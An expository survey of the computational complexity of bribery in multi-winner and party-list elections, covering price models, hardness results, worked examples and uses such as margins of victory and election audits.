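# Bribery in multi-winner elections: limited voting, cumulative voting, proportional approval voting and the single transferable vote

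## What a bribery problem asks when several seats are filled

A multi-winner election fills several seats from a single set of ballots. Voters elect parliaments and city councils this way, and juries and employers draw up shortlists similarly. The winners form a committee, and k is the number of seats. A bribery problem is the question of whether someone who knows how everyone will vote, and what it would cost to change each ballot, can get a particular candidate onto the committee with a fixed budget. Such problems belong to computational social choice, a field that treats voting rules as algorithms and studies how hard the rules are to run and to rig.

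The changes a briber can buy depend on the type of ballot. Limited voting and proportional approval voting (PAV) both use approval ballots, on which voters mark the candidates they find acceptable. With k seats to fill, limited voting gives each voter fewer than k marks, and the k candidates with the most marks win. PAV sets no limit, but a voter's second approved candidate on the committee adds less to the committee's score than the first, and the third adds less again. Cumulative voting gives each voter a fixed number of points and lets them give several to one candidate. Under the single transferable vote (STV), voters rank the candidates. Candidates who reach a quota win seats, the weakest are eliminated, and votes transfer to later choices.

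### The problem and its prices

Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2006), in *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, posed the problem for elections with one winner. Researchers had by then studied manipulation, where voters misstate their own preferences, and control, where an organiser adds or removes candidates or voters. Nobody seemed to have studied an outsider who pays voters to change their ballots. In the simplest version every voter costs the same, so the briber only needs to know whether B changed ballots are enough. In a richer version each voter has a price and B is a sum of money. Faliszewski and Rothe (2015), in *Control and Bribery in Voting*, gave a general form with price functions, and Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2016), in *Complexity of Shift Bribery in Committee Elections*, put a question of this kind for committees. Put together, an instance of the problem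 consists of

- m candidates, one of whom is the preferred candidate p, and a number of seats k;
- the ballots b₁, …, bₙ that the n voters would cast if nobody interfered;
- for each voter i a price function πᵢ, where πᵢ(b) is the cost of getting that voter to cast ballot b, and πᵢ(bᵢ) = 0;
- a budget B.

The question is whether there are new ballots b′₁, …, b′ₙ such that π₁(b′₁) + … + πₙ(b′ₙ) ≤ B and the voting rule, run on the new ballots, gives p one of the k seats.

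Listing every price is impractical, because ten candidates allow 3,628,800 different rankings and each voter would need a price for every one. Researchers therefore use price functions with a short description. The 2006 versions use whole-ballot bribery, in which the briber pays a voter one unit, or a flat fee that varies from voter to voter, and may then change the ballot in any way for that price.

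In itemised bribery, the briber pays for each small change to a ballot, because a voter may be willing to exchange a second and third favourite but still refuse to reverse the whole list. On rankings, the small change is a swap of two neighbours. *Swap Bribery* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2009) gives every voter a price for swapping each pair of candidates. Turning the ranking a, b, c into c, b, a takes three swaps (a with b, a with c, b with c), and the briber pays for all three. The paper proves that the cheapest way to turn one ranking into another is to swap, once each, the pairs that the two rankings order differently, and no others. The price of a given change is therefore easy to compute, and the hard part is deciding which ballots to change and into what. In shift bribery, a special case, the briber may only move the preferred candidate p upwards, which is roughly what a campaign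 does when it praises its own candidate and leaves the rivals alone.

On approval ballots, the small changes are adding an approval, deleting one, and moving one from one candidate to another within a ballot. On a cumulative ballot, the natural small change is moving a single point between candidates. *Bribery as a Measure of Candidate Success* (Faliszewski, Skowron and Talmon, 2017) studies the approval versions and gives a small election in which the number of changes needed depends heavily on which kind is allowed. Nine voters approve some of the candidates a, b, c and p, the totals are 7, 5, 4 and 1, and the two highest totals win. A briber who can only add approvals needs four to bring p level with b. A briber who can only delete them needs seven, four from b and three from c, to bring both down to p's total of 1. A briber who can move approvals needs three moves, two from b to p and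 one from c to p.

### Which result the briber wants

A bribe is constructive if it is meant to make a chosen candidate win, and destructive if it is meant to stop one from winning. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008), in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*, point out that ordinary voters express both aims, some naming a favourite and others saying "Anyone but him." With several seats, a briber may also want to remove one particular member from the committee, or may be content with any change in its membership. The briber may also care about a whole group, as in the seat targets for coalitions of parties that Barr, Aumann and Kraus (2025) examine in *Bribery for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections*. Faliszewski and Rothe describe an approach from work on control that treats such aims together by giving every candidate a value and maximising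 the total value of the committee. The aim is constructive when only the chosen candidate has any value, and destructive when everyone except one despised candidate has the same value.

The margin of victory is the smallest number of ballots that would have to change to alter who wins the seats. A committee of fixed size can change only if some loser gets in. Leaving ties aside, we can therefore find the margin by solving the constructive bribery problem for each loser, with every ballot priced at one unit, and taking the lowest cost.

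Ties need a decision. When totals are level, many rules in this literature return all the tied committees and leave the choice among them open. Bredereck and colleagues count the bribe a success if p sits on at least one of these committees, and so do Faliszewski, Skowron and Talmon, though both papers acknowledge that one might as naturally require p to sit on all of them. The choice rarely moves a problem from easy to hard. It does change the count, as the election with nine voters shows once the stricter requirement is worked through:

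| What the briber pays for | Cost for p to tie for the second seat | Cost for p to win it outright |
|---|---|---|
| Whole ballots | 2 | 3 |
| Added approvals | 4 | 5 |
| Deleted approvals | 7 | 9 |
| Moved approvals | 3 | 3 |

Requiring p to win outright adds the most work for the deleting briber, who must remove all nine approvals of b and c because p has only one. The moving briber needs no extra moves, because the third move already gives p 4 approvals and leaves b and c with 3 each.

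### Easy, hard, and in between

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, and theorists treat problems with such algorithms as easy. One example is bribery under plurality voting, where each voter names one candidate and the highest total wins. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2009) prove that a greedy method is optimal when every voter costs one unit. As long as p is not winning, the briber pays one supporter of a current winner to vote for p instead. This takes at most n rounds.

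A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows of such an algorithm, and few expect one to exist. Plurality bribery becomes NP-hard when voters have both weights and prices. The proof uses a known NP-hard problem, which is to decide whether some of a given list of whole numbers adding up to 2S add up to exactly S. Each number becomes a voter whose weight and price both equal that number. All the voters support a rival c, and the briber has a budget of S. The briber cannot buy more weight than S, and the briber's candidate p needs S to draw level with c, so a successful bribe exists exactly when some of the numbers add up to S. If voters have only weights or only prices, a polynomial-time algorithm exists. Under approval voting, bribery is NP-complete even when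 there is one seat and every voter's price is one unit.

NP-hardness concerns finding the exact optimum on every input, so a polynomial-time algorithm may still find an approximate optimum or solve some restricted inputs exactly. An approximation algorithm might, for example, find a bribe that costs at most twice the cheapest. Faliszewski, Skowron and Talmon studied approximation for satisfaction approval voting, a rule that splits each voter's single point equally among the candidates the voter approves. If the briber may add approvals only for p, a factor of two is achievable in polynomial time, but if the briber may add approvals for any candidate, at varying prices, no constant factor is achievable in polynomial time unless P = NP. Adding an approval for another candidate shrinks the shares of everyone else on that ballot. Choosing which ballots to dilute this way amounts to covering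 a set with as few subsets as possible, which is hard even to approximate.

The other relief is fixed-parameter tractability. A problem has this property if it can be solved in time that is a function of one quantity, such as the number of candidates, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the input. The function may grow steeply. *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek, 2026) gives the example 2ᵐ · m · n, where m is the number of candidates and n the number of voters. With ten candidates that is about ten thousand steps per voter, and a hundred times as many voters require a hundred times as many steps.

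A weaker guarantee can look similar but be of no use for real elections. Elkind and colleagues showed that, for any rule that ignores the order of the ballots and has an easily computed winner, swap bribery is polynomial once the number of candidates is fixed. Their method runs through every possible collection of ballots. With n voters and m candidates, they bound the number of collections by n raised to the power m!, which is 1 followed by 48 zeros for 100 voters and four candidates.

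Extra seats can by themselves make a bribery problem computationally harder, so results for one winner do not automatically carry over. Bredereck and colleagues studied shift bribery under Borda scoring, where a ranking gives m − 1 points to its first candidate, m − 2 to the second and so on down to zero. With a single winner, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of positions by which the briber must move p. When the k highest Borda scores win seats, the same problem becomes W[1]-hard, which theorists take as strong evidence that no fixed-parameter algorithm exists.

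### Why anyone computes this

The oldest motive for studying these problems is to protect elections. Around 1990 Bartholdi, Tovey, Trick and Orlin suggested that if nobody can prevent rigging, the next best thing may be a voting rule under which rigging is too hard to work out. The 2008 paper on Llull and Copeland voting gives the example of a committee chair who would need a million years to find the right scheme, and so for practical purposes can't do it. The thesis *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) applies the same reasoning to bribery, taking the hardness of even restricted kinds as support for the view that bribery may be infeasible in practice.

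NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that bribery is hard in a typical election. Walsh (2010), in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, raised this objection about the related problem of strategic voting, where theory and experiments both suggested that typical instances are often easy. In 2008, defenders of worst-case study had argued that it must come first, because there is no point in asking how often a problem is hard before anyone knows that it is hard at all. They added that the existing results on frequency relied on particular distributions or doubtful notions of tractability. This is a fair defence of the research programme, but it gives little help to an election official who wants to know whether a briber with a computer will fail.

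*Continuous Computational Social Choice* (Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues, 2026) replaces the finite list of voters with a continuum, so that the briber can buy any fraction of a group of like-minded voters. Whole-ballot bribery with prices can then be solved in polynomial time for every rule that awards points by position in a ranking, although the ordinary version is NP-hard for many of them. Much of the hardness evidently came from having to bribe whole voters. With a hundred thousand voters, rounding a fractional plan to whole people should cost a briber very little, so this hardness seems to give mass elections little protection.

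Under Borda scores with freely varying swap prices, the problem stays NP-hard in the continuum, even if the briber can reach only one type of voter. The complexity also depends on how swaps are priced. Under the rule that gives a point to each voter's top t candidates, bribery can be solved in polynomial time if every swap costs one unit. If the price depends on the two candidates' positions in the ranking, the problem is NP-complete for every fixed t of at least two, but polynomial in the continuum. All these results are for one seat.

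Bribery problems have two further uses that don't involve attackers, and for these computational hardness is only a drawback. One is to tell losing candidates how close they came to a seat, which a plain score often doesn't show. STV has no natural score, and the round in which a candidate is eliminated is a poor substitute because a tiny change in the ballots can reorder the eliminations. Scores for whole committees don't help much either, because 20 candidates and five seats make 15,504 possible committees. Faliszewski, Skowron and Talmon propose reporting the cheapest bribe that would have given the candidate a seat. This measure has the same meaning under every rule, and a campaign manager can read it as how much more persuasion the candidate needed.

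The other use is in election audits. A detailed check is worth its cost if a handful of altered ballots could have changed the outcome. Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2017), in *Towards Computing the Margin of Victory in STV Elections*, add that the margin helps officials judge whether a known mistake, such as a lost ballot box, casts doubt on the result.

### What the problem takes for granted

The standard problem simplifies the briber's task by assuming, among other things, that the briber knows every ballot before acting and that bribed voters do exactly as they are told. Karia, Mallick and Dey (2022), in *How Hard is Safe Bribery?*, found the second assumption in all the earlier work they knew of. They give the example of a plurality election with 10 votes for a, 8 for b and 4 for c. The briber likes c best and b least, and pays six of a's voters to switch to c. If all six obey, c wins with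 10 votes. If only three do, a and c have 7 votes each and b wins with 8, the worst outcome for the briber. They therefore look for bribes that can never leave the briber worse off than before, whichever voters obey.

The problem also assumes that nobody else reacts. Among the exceptions, *Protecting Elections by Recounting Ballots* (2019) includes a defender who can respond to the attack, and *Computational Complexity Characterization of Protecting Elections from Bribery* (2020) includes one who spends a budget on rewarding voters so that the attacker can no longer buy them.

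All of these assumptions favour the briber, so the computed cost is best read as a lower bound. A real briber, with limited information, unreliable voters and alert opponents, would have to spend at least that much. These assumptions don't matter to an auditor, because the margin depends only on the ballots already cast.

### One election for every rule

We can compare the rules using one small election, in which 100 voters fill three seats from four candidates. Eighty voters support party A, whose candidates are a₁, a₂ and a₃, and the other 20 support only p. On approval ballots, the 80 approve all three party candidates and the 20 approve only p. On cumulative ballots, the 80 divide their points among the party's candidates and the 20 give all their points to p. On ranked ballots, the 80 place all three party candidates above p and the 20 place p first. If party A's voters divide their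 support evenly enough among its candidates, the party wins all three seats under each of the four rules.

Each bribed voter costs one unit, and the briber may rewrite that voter's ballot completely. In each case, the problem is to find how many of the 80 voters the briber must pay for p to win a seat without a tie.

Because there are four candidates for three seats, every possible committee either is the original one or includes p. Getting p in, getting any of party A's candidates out, and changing the result at all are therefore the same task, and the number of bribed voters is also the margin of victory. A bribe also cannot backfire as it did in the election with 10, 8 and 4 votes. If some of the paid voters ignore their instructions, at worst party A keeps its three seats and the briber has wasted the money.

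## Party lists: the case already worked out, and how to restate it for other rules

In the election with 100 voters, the briber wants a seat for one candidate, but someone trying to influence a parliament may have a different goal. In many parliaments no party has a majority, and a party that gains seats can still end up in opposition if its likely partners lose seats. Barr and colleagues therefore consider a briber who wants a coalition of parties to reach a certain share of the seats together. Put and Faliszewski worked out the single-party case in 2016, and the coalition problem uses the same method of turning ballots into seats.

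### Shares, thresholds and the two targets

Each voter ranks the m parties, and the parties earn points from each ranking, either by plurality, with one point for the top-ranked party, or by Borda scoring. A party's share of the seats equals its share of the points. The model does no rounding, so a party may hold 0.6 of a seat.

Many countries also set a threshold, a minimum share of the vote that a party needs to get any seats. In the model, a party with less than a fraction t of all points becomes inactive. It gets nothing, and its points drop out of the total that the other parties divide:

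share(c) = points(c) ÷ (points of all active parties) if c is active, and 0 otherwise.

The briber's first possible target is for the coalition to win a share φ of the seats, for instance half. The second target also requires one preferred party in the coalition to hold at least a fraction ρ of the coalition's seats. A briber who wants that party to lead the coalition needs the second target.

The paper illustrates both targets with a plurality election in which 35 of 100 voters vote for X, 15 for Y and 50 for Z. The briber wants the coalition of X and Y to have half the seats. Without a threshold, it already does. With a threshold of 20%, Y becomes inactive and X holds 35 of the remaining 85 votes, or 41%. Suppose X's voters cost $1 each to bribe and Z's voters cost $2.

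| Bribe | Votes for X, Y, Z | Coalition's share | X's part of the coalition | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35, 15, 50 | 41% | 100% | $0 |
| 8 from Z to X | 43, 15, 42 | 51% | 100% | $16 |
| 5 from Z to Y | 35, 20, 45 | 55% | 64% | $10 |
| 5 from X to Y | 30, 20, 50 | 50% | 60% | $5 |
| 3 from X and 2 from Z to Y | 32, 20, 48 | 52% | 62% | $7 |

The cheapest way to reach half the seats is to bribe five of X's supporters to switch to Y, which takes no votes from the opponent. Y then passes the threshold, so 15 wasted votes now count. If X must also hold 61% of the coalition's seats, this bribe falls one percentage point short, and the cheapest bribe is the last one in the table.

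### Choosing whom to pay before choosing how they vote

Under plurality with one price per voter, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, even with a threshold and a preferred party. A voter's price is the same whichever party they are paid to vote for, so the algorithm can first choose which voters to pay and decide their new votes later. Barr and colleagues call this intermediate stage an undetermined bribe.

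Within each party the briber always buys the cheapest voters, so only the number bought from each party matters. For every opposition party, the algorithm lists the cost of buying 0, 1, 2 or more of its voters and the number of active votes the party then has left, which is zero if the party drops below the threshold. The algorithm then merges the parties one at a time. To buy *ℓ* voters from two parties and leave them *a* active votes in total, it tries every way of splitting *ℓ* and *a* between the two and keeps the cheapest. This method of building a large answer from a table of smaller ones is called dynamic programming. The algorithm handles the preferred party's partners the same way, but also tracks *d*, the number of votes the briber will later give them.

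The resulting table gives the lowest cost for every combination of four numbers: the voters bought (ℓ), the opposition's remaining active votes, the votes to hand to the partners (d), and the partners' active votes afterwards. None of the four exceeds n, so the table has at most (n + 1)⁴ entries. For each entry, the preferred party receives the ℓ − d bought votes that the partners don't use. If ℓ − d is negative, the briber must buy the missing votes from the preferred party's own supporters. The last step is to check each entry against the budget, the threshold and the two targets.

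The $7 bribe is the entry with ℓ = 2 and d = 5. Buying two of Z's voters costs $4 and leaves Z with 48 votes. Y needs five more votes to reach 20, so the briber buys the other three from X for another $3. X ends with 35 + 2 − 5 = 32.

### Where the problem turns hard

The results depend on the points, the threshold and how voters charge. Shift and swap prices work as in the previous section, except that under shift prices the briber can now move any of the coalition's parties upwards. The entries are the same for both targets.

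| | One price per voter | Shift prices | Swap prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, no threshold | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Plurality, threshold | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Borda, no threshold | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Borda, threshold | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Under plurality without a threshold, only three totals matter: the votes for the preferred party, for its partners and for the opposition. Each voter therefore has three relevant prices, one for bringing a party from each group to the top of the ballot. For any given totals, the briber must assign the required number of voters to each group at the lowest cost. This is a minimum-cost flow problem, which has fast algorithms, and with n voters there are only about n² combinations of totals to try.

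A threshold makes each party's own total matter as well. The hardness proof for shift prices starts from the problem of deciding whether some of a given collection of four-element sets together contain each element exactly once, when every element belongs to exactly three sets. Barr and colleagues turn each set into a coalition party and each of the n elements into a voter. These voters all support one rival party, and each ranks the three parties whose sets contain its element just below that rival. Another n supporters of the rival are too expensive to bribe, and a party needs four votes to clear the threshold.

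The coalition can reach half the seats only if all n affordable voters switch and none of their votes is wasted. Each coalition party can attract only the four voters whose elements are in its set, so to avoid wasting votes it must win all four or none. The sets of the parties that win all four then form a solution to the puzzle.

This difficulty disappears when each voter has a single price, because the briber can assign a bought voter to whichever party is short of votes. It also disappears when the briber is promoting one party, since every bought vote goes to that party. That is why shift bribery for a single party under plurality can still be solved in polynomial time with a threshold, as Put and Faliszewski showed.

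Real elections have few parties, so this hardness result matters much less in practice. A briber can try every set of parties that might pass the threshold, which is 4,096 sets for 12 parties. For each set, finding the cheapest bribery is again a minimum-cost flow problem, with a minimum or maximum number of votes for each party.

Under Borda scoring without a threshold, bribery is easier in party-list elections than in single-winner elections, where it is NP-hard even if every voter costs one unit. A single winner has to beat each rival separately, but a coalition that wants a share of the seats needs only enough points in total, and every ballot is worth the same number of points, m(m − 1)/2. The algorithm can therefore find the cheapest way for each voter to give the coalition each possible number of points, then combine the results across voters. If swap prices vary freely, the problem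 is hard even with a single voter, because rearranging one ballot optimally is already hard.

With a threshold, the briber again has to deal with each rival party separately. In the proof for Borda with a threshold, the coalition must win every seat, so the briber has to push every opposing party below the threshold. Each bribed ballot can lower the scores of four opponents by a large amount, and choosing which ballots to bribe leads to the same set problem as before.

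The Borda rows are mainly of theoretical interest because a party that every voter ranks first would get very few seats, as Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Tamper with a Parliament*. With m parties, its share would be 2/m, so if there were ten parties it would hold a fifth of the parliament and the other nine could outvote it.

### Whole seats and real thresholds

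Bredereck and colleagues find that, for a single party in one national district, the cheapest way to reach a given number of seats can be computed in polynomial time, even though votes must be rounded to whole seats. This holds with or without a threshold under the Sainte-Laguë and largest-remainder methods, and under the D'Hondt method, which divides each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on and gives the seats to the largest results.

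For D'Hondt and Sainte-Laguë, the algorithm moves as many votes to the favoured party as the budget allows. For each rival and each number of seats, it then computes how many votes the rival must lose to hold at most that many seats when the favoured party claims the last seat it wants. Dynamic programming again combines these results across the rivals.

With several districts, bribing voters to reach a given number of seats is still solvable in polynomial time, but bribing them to win more seats than any other party becomes NP-hard. The second problem is harder because the briber has to take seats from particular rivals, and the rivals who can lose seats differ from district to district.

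The same paper tests how much a briber can gain from an electoral threshold. In its experiments, the briber can change 0.25% of the votes in recent Austrian, Dutch and Israeli elections and wants as many extra seats as possible for the strongest party. The researchers varied the threshold and computed the best bribe for each value. At many thresholds the party gained at most one seat, but at some the gain jumped to 3.3% of the parliament in the Netherlands, 4.4% in Austria and 12.5% in Israel, where changing about 12,000 votes gained the party 15 of the 120 seats.

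The jumps came mainly where a smaller party stood just above the threshold. Pushing it below frees all its seats, and the strongest party picks up many of them. In Austria this happened at thresholds of 1.87% and 8.10%, but the legal threshold is 4%. The largest gains therefore occur when a party is close to the threshold, and don't show how exposed these countries typically are.

Finding the optimal bribe matters most for large parties. For the strongest party in the 2023 Dutch election, simple strategies such as taking votes from the weakest or strongest rival needed 5 to 6.6 times as many votes as the optimal bribe to win one more seat. For the weakest party in each of the three countries, all strategies needed the same number of votes, because the party only had to reach the threshold. Finding the optimal bribe requires exact vote counts, which a campaign working from polls doesn't have.

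Bredereck and colleagues propose that if a party falls below the threshold, each of its supporters' votes should go to the party that voter likes best among those above it. Finding an optimal bribe then becomes NP-hard, even in a single district. As in STV, a vote would transfer when its first choice fails. The change would also waste fewer votes, which seems the better reason to adopt it, since NP-hardness is a limited defence against bribery.

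### Coalitions and control

*Coalition Tactics* (Barr, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies the coalition problem again, but only under plurality. Its bribery results match the first two rows of the table, so under plurality the price structure determines whether a threshold makes the problem hard. Its new results are about control, in which an organiser adds or removes voters or parties without changing any voter's preferences.

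The problems of adding and deleting voters can both be solved in polynomial time, even with a threshold and a preferred party. Each voter has a fixed ballot and a price, so the organiser only has to decide how many voters to add or remove for each party.

Adding or deleting parties is harder, because supporters of a deleted party move to their next choice. The paper gives an example with 75 voters, a 15% threshold, a coalition of p₁, c₁ and c₂, and two opposing parties, o₁ and o₂. The organiser wants the coalition to have half the active votes, and p₁ to have half of the coalition's votes.

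| Party removed | Coalition's share | p₁'s part of the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 100% |
| o₁ | 73% | 45% |
| o₂ | 62% | 50% |
| c₁ | 27% | 100% |
| c₂ | 31% | 100% |

Removing o₁, the largest opponent, helps the coalition most, but it sends so many votes to c₁ that p₁ no longer has half of the coalition's share. Only removing o₂ meets both targets.

If there is no threshold and only the coalition's share matters, the organiser cannot gain by deleting one of the coalition's own parties, which can only send votes to opponents, or by adding an opposing party, which can only take votes from the coalition. In all the other cases the problem is W[1]-hard or W[2]-hard in the number of parties added or deleted, so a fast algorithm is unlikely even when that number is small.

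One of the proofs uses voters who rank two minor parties ahead of p₁. Such a voter moves to p₁ only if the organiser deletes both. To gain the most votes from k deletions, the organiser must find k parties such that every pair of them fills the top two places on some voter's ballot. This is the same as finding k people in a network who all know each other, a standard hard problem. Here too, the problem is easy when there are few parties. With 12, for example, the organiser can try every subset.

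### The same problem for a committee

Limited voting, cumulative voting, PAV and STV elect individuals, so a coalition becomes a set of candidates and its target a number of seats. The problem from the previous section needs two changes. In place of the preferred candidate, the briber now has

- a set A of candidates and a number s, from 1 up to the number of seats k;
- optionally, one named candidate p in A.

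The question is whether the briber can change ballots within the budget so that the committee has at least s members from A, including p if the briber has named such a candidate. If s is the smallest majority of k, this is the problem of building a governing majority in a parliament. If A = {p} and s = 1, it is the problem of getting one candidate elected.

The ratio ρ has no direct counterpart for a single person, who either has a seat or does not. If the preferred member of the coalition is a slate of several candidates, a second minimum number of seats can replace ρ.

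The definition also covers destructive aims. A committee has exactly k members, so holding a set of candidates to at most s seats is the same as winning at least k − s seats for the other candidates. Keeping the set out entirely is the case s = 0, where the other candidates must win all k seats.

### What no longer adds up

In the party model without a threshold, a vote for any member of the coalition is worth the same whatever the other voters do. Under plurality with 100 voters, it is worth 1% of the parliament. The briber can therefore add up the effects of bribes one vote at a time. When voters elect individuals, the number of seats a set of candidates wins depends on how their support is divided among them.

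The single non-transferable vote (SNTV), the form of limited voting in which each voter has one vote, shows this most clearly. Suppose that 100 voters fill three seats, and that slate A has 60 votes and slate B has 40. The party model gives A 1.8 seats however its supporters divide their votes. Under SNTV the three candidates with the most votes win, and A can end up with one, two or three seats:

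| Votes for A's candidates | Votes for B's candidates | Seats for A | Seats for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 14, 13, 13 | 3 | 0 |
| 30, 30, 0 | 40, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 58, 1, 1 | 20, 20, 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, suppose a briber working for A pays ten supporters of B's second candidate. If they switch to A's second candidate, that candidate leads by 11 votes to 10 and A wins another seat. If they switch to A's first candidate, who already has 58 votes, A gains nothing. The briber could also win A the second seat by moving 20 votes from A's first candidate to A's second, without taking any votes from B.

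The 20% threshold had the same effect on a smaller scale. Votes for Y won no seats until Y reached the threshold, and the cheapest bribe moved votes from X to Y within the coalition. In a committee election every candidate faces a similar threshold, but it depends on the rivals' totals, which the bribe itself changes. Under PAV and STV a voter can support a whole slate with one ballot, which weakens the effect, but a vote for the slate still has no fixed value in seats.

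Rounding also matters more in a small committee. In a parliament of 120, one seat is less than 1% of the total, so a model with fractional seats is a reasonable approximation. In the election with 100 voters and three seats, the same model gives p's 20 supporters 0.6 of a seat. The briber cares only whether p gets a seat, and the fraction doesn't show how much it would cost to secure one.

Some of the party-list results also hold for PAV. Party-list elections are approval elections in which every voter approves exactly the candidates of one party, and on such ballots PAV allocates seats by the D'Hondt method. If each party has at least k candidates, a bribe that wins a party s seats under D'Hondt therefore wins them under PAV too. The party-list algorithm gives an upper limit on the price under PAV, but the minimum may be lower because a bribed voter could approve candidates from several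 parties.

### Has anyone solved it?

Nobody appears to have solved the coalition version for any of the four rules. The 2025 paper ends by naming them as the obvious next step, but *Coalition Tactics* covers only party lists. Its open problems are party splits and mergers, changes to the threshold, and competition among several bribers, not these four rules.

*Coalition Tactics* lists four related targets for committees from earlier work on manipulation, control and bribery: electing exactly a desired set, reaching a minimum total value of the winners, electing as many members of a desired set as possible, and keeping a set of undesired candidates out. The third is another form of the coalition target, but the work cited for it concerns manipulation and control, not bribery. The fourth comes from Yang's work on destructive bribery under approval ballots and corresponds to the extreme case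 s = k. Bribery for an intermediate number of seats, such as a majority, remains an open problem.

Results for a single candidate settle part of that question. Buying one candidate a seat is the special case of the coalition problem with A = {p} and s = 1, so if it is NP-hard under some rule, the coalition problem is NP-hard under that rule too. A fast algorithm for a single candidate doesn't automatically extend to coalitions, because it doesn't have to decide how a slate should divide its votes.

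## Limited voting

Under limited voting, each voter has v votes, fewer than the number of seats k, and can give each candidate at most one. With v = 1 it is the single non-transferable vote (SNTV). Raising v to k gives block voting, where a voter can support a full committee. Spanish voters elect most of their senators by limited voting, with three votes for four seats in the mainland provinces. Japan elected its lower house by SNTV until 1993, and many English councils use block voting in wards with several seats.

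*Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Multi-Winner Elections* (Meir, Procaccia and colleagues, 2008) treats all the rules from v = 1 to v = k as one family. This grouping is useful for studying bribery because both the price of a seat and the difficulty of computing it rise with v.

### The price of a seat in the election with 100 voters

Under SNTV, party A's 80 voters split 27, 27 and 26 among a₁, a₂ and a₃, and p has 20 votes. The briber only has to get p past a₃. Each bribe moves one voter from a₃ to p, which narrows the six-vote gap by two. Three bribes produce a tie at 23, and a fourth puts p ahead by 24 to 22.

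The same reasoning works for any v when p has to overtake only one rival. If the weakest winner leads p by g votes, p needs ⌊g/2⌋ + 1 bribes to win outright.

| Votes per voter | Party A's totals | p's total | Gap | Bribed voters | p against a₃ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (SNTV) | 27, 27, 26 | 20 | 6 | 4 | 24 to 22 |
| 2 | 54, 53, 53 | 20 | 33 | 17 | 37 to 36 |
| 3 (block voting) | 80, 80, 80 | 20 | 60 | 31 | 51 to 49 |

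Each extra vote per voter gives party A another 80 votes to share among three candidates, about 27 each. The extra votes don't help p, whose supporters like nobody else, so the number of voters who must be bribed rises by about 13 with each one. Under SNTV, p is close to winning without any bribe, since 26 of the 100 votes would guarantee a seat however party A's voters divided theirs.

These figures assume that voters may leave votes unused. In the family of rules that Meir and colleagues define, every voter must cast exactly v votes, so p's supporters in this election would have to give their remaining votes to party A. If they spread those votes evenly among A's candidates, the price rises from 17 to 21 with two votes and from 31 to 37 under block voting.

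In all of these cases the briber makes one useful change to each ballot, moving a vote from a₃ to p, so the price would be the same if the briber paid for each moved vote instead of each voter. Paying for whole ballots helps the briber only if p must overtake several rivals to win a seat, because one bought ballot can then take votes from two or three of them. The problem is hard because the briber must choose the ballots that do this best.

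### One vote each: easy

Under SNTV, changing one ballot takes a vote from at most one rival, so a simple count finds the cheapest bribe when every voter costs one unit. Suppose the briber buys b voters, who all switch to p, the candidate the briber wants elected. The k − 1 strongest rivals can keep their seats, but every other rival must end up below p's new total. The bribe works if the votes these other rivals must lose add up to at most b, so the briber tries b = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it does.

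For example, suppose two seats are at stake, the rivals have 30, 22, 21 and 19 votes, and p has 15. With four bribes p reaches 19, but the three weakest rivals would have to fall to 18, which takes eight votes. With five bribes p reaches 20 and they only have to fall to 19, which takes three votes from one and two from another. The briber therefore has to bribe five voters.

The problem can still be solved in polynomial time if voters charge different prices, as Bredereck and colleagues proved for shift bribery. Under SNTV the only useful shift moves the preferred candidate p to the top of a voter's ranking, and under block voting it moves p into the last of the k places that earn a vote. In both cases p displaces exactly one rival, and each voter in effect has a single price.

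Their algorithm tries each possible final total for p. It takes votes from the rivals who are cheapest to bring down to that total, then buys the cheapest remaining votes until p reaches it. This can overpay when prices differ. Suppose there are two seats, rival a has four voters who charge 5 units each, rival b has six voters who charge 2 units each, and p has no votes. Buying three of b's voters costs 6 units and leaves p and b tied on 3 votes, which counts as a success under the paper's treatment of ties. For a final total of 3, however, the algorithm takes one vote from a for 5 units, because bringing b down to 3 would cost 6, and must then buy two more votes for 4. The cheapest bribe it finds for any total costs 8 units.

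The theorem still holds, because the kind of dynamic programming used for party lists finds the optimum. For each possible final vote total of p, a table records the lowest cost of buying a given number of voters while leaving a given number of rivals ahead of p.

The coalition problem from the previous section, where the briber wants at least s seats for a set A of candidates, is also easy under SNTV. Nobody seems to have published an algorithm for it, but a short one exists when every voter costs one unit. The briber picks a total T that s candidates could all reach with the votes available, then counts the votes that the s strongest members of A lack to reach T. The briber also counts the votes by which A's opponents exceed T, leaving out the k − s strongest opponents, who may keep their seats. One bribed voter can both supply a missing vote and remove a surplus vote, so the cost for this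 T is the larger of the two counts. The briber tries every such T and chooses the cheapest.

In the earlier example, slate A had 58, 1 and 1 votes and slate B had 20, 20 and 0, with three seats to fill. For A to win two seats with T = 11, its second candidate needs 10 more votes and B's second candidate must lose 9. Ten bribes are enough, and no fewer will work. The calculation also determines how the slate should divide its votes.

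### Two votes each: easy for few seats, hard for many

When each voter has two votes, one ballot can support two rivals. If each rival has one vote too many, the briber can remove both extra votes by bribing one voter who supports both, instead of two voters who each support one.

Lin (2010), in *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections*, solved this for a single seat when every voter charges one unit. Since every bribed voter will support p, the number of bribes fixes p's final total, and hence how many votes each rival must lose. In a graph with a point for each rival and a line for each ballot that supports two rivals, the briber must choose a limited number of lines so that each point touches at least as many chosen lines as the votes that rival must lose. This is a version of the edge cover problem, which is closely related to pairing people up and has fast algorithms. In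 Lin's model voters must use both votes, so the algorithm also has to find rivals who can safely receive each bribed voter's second vote. Lin left open the version in which voters charge different prices.

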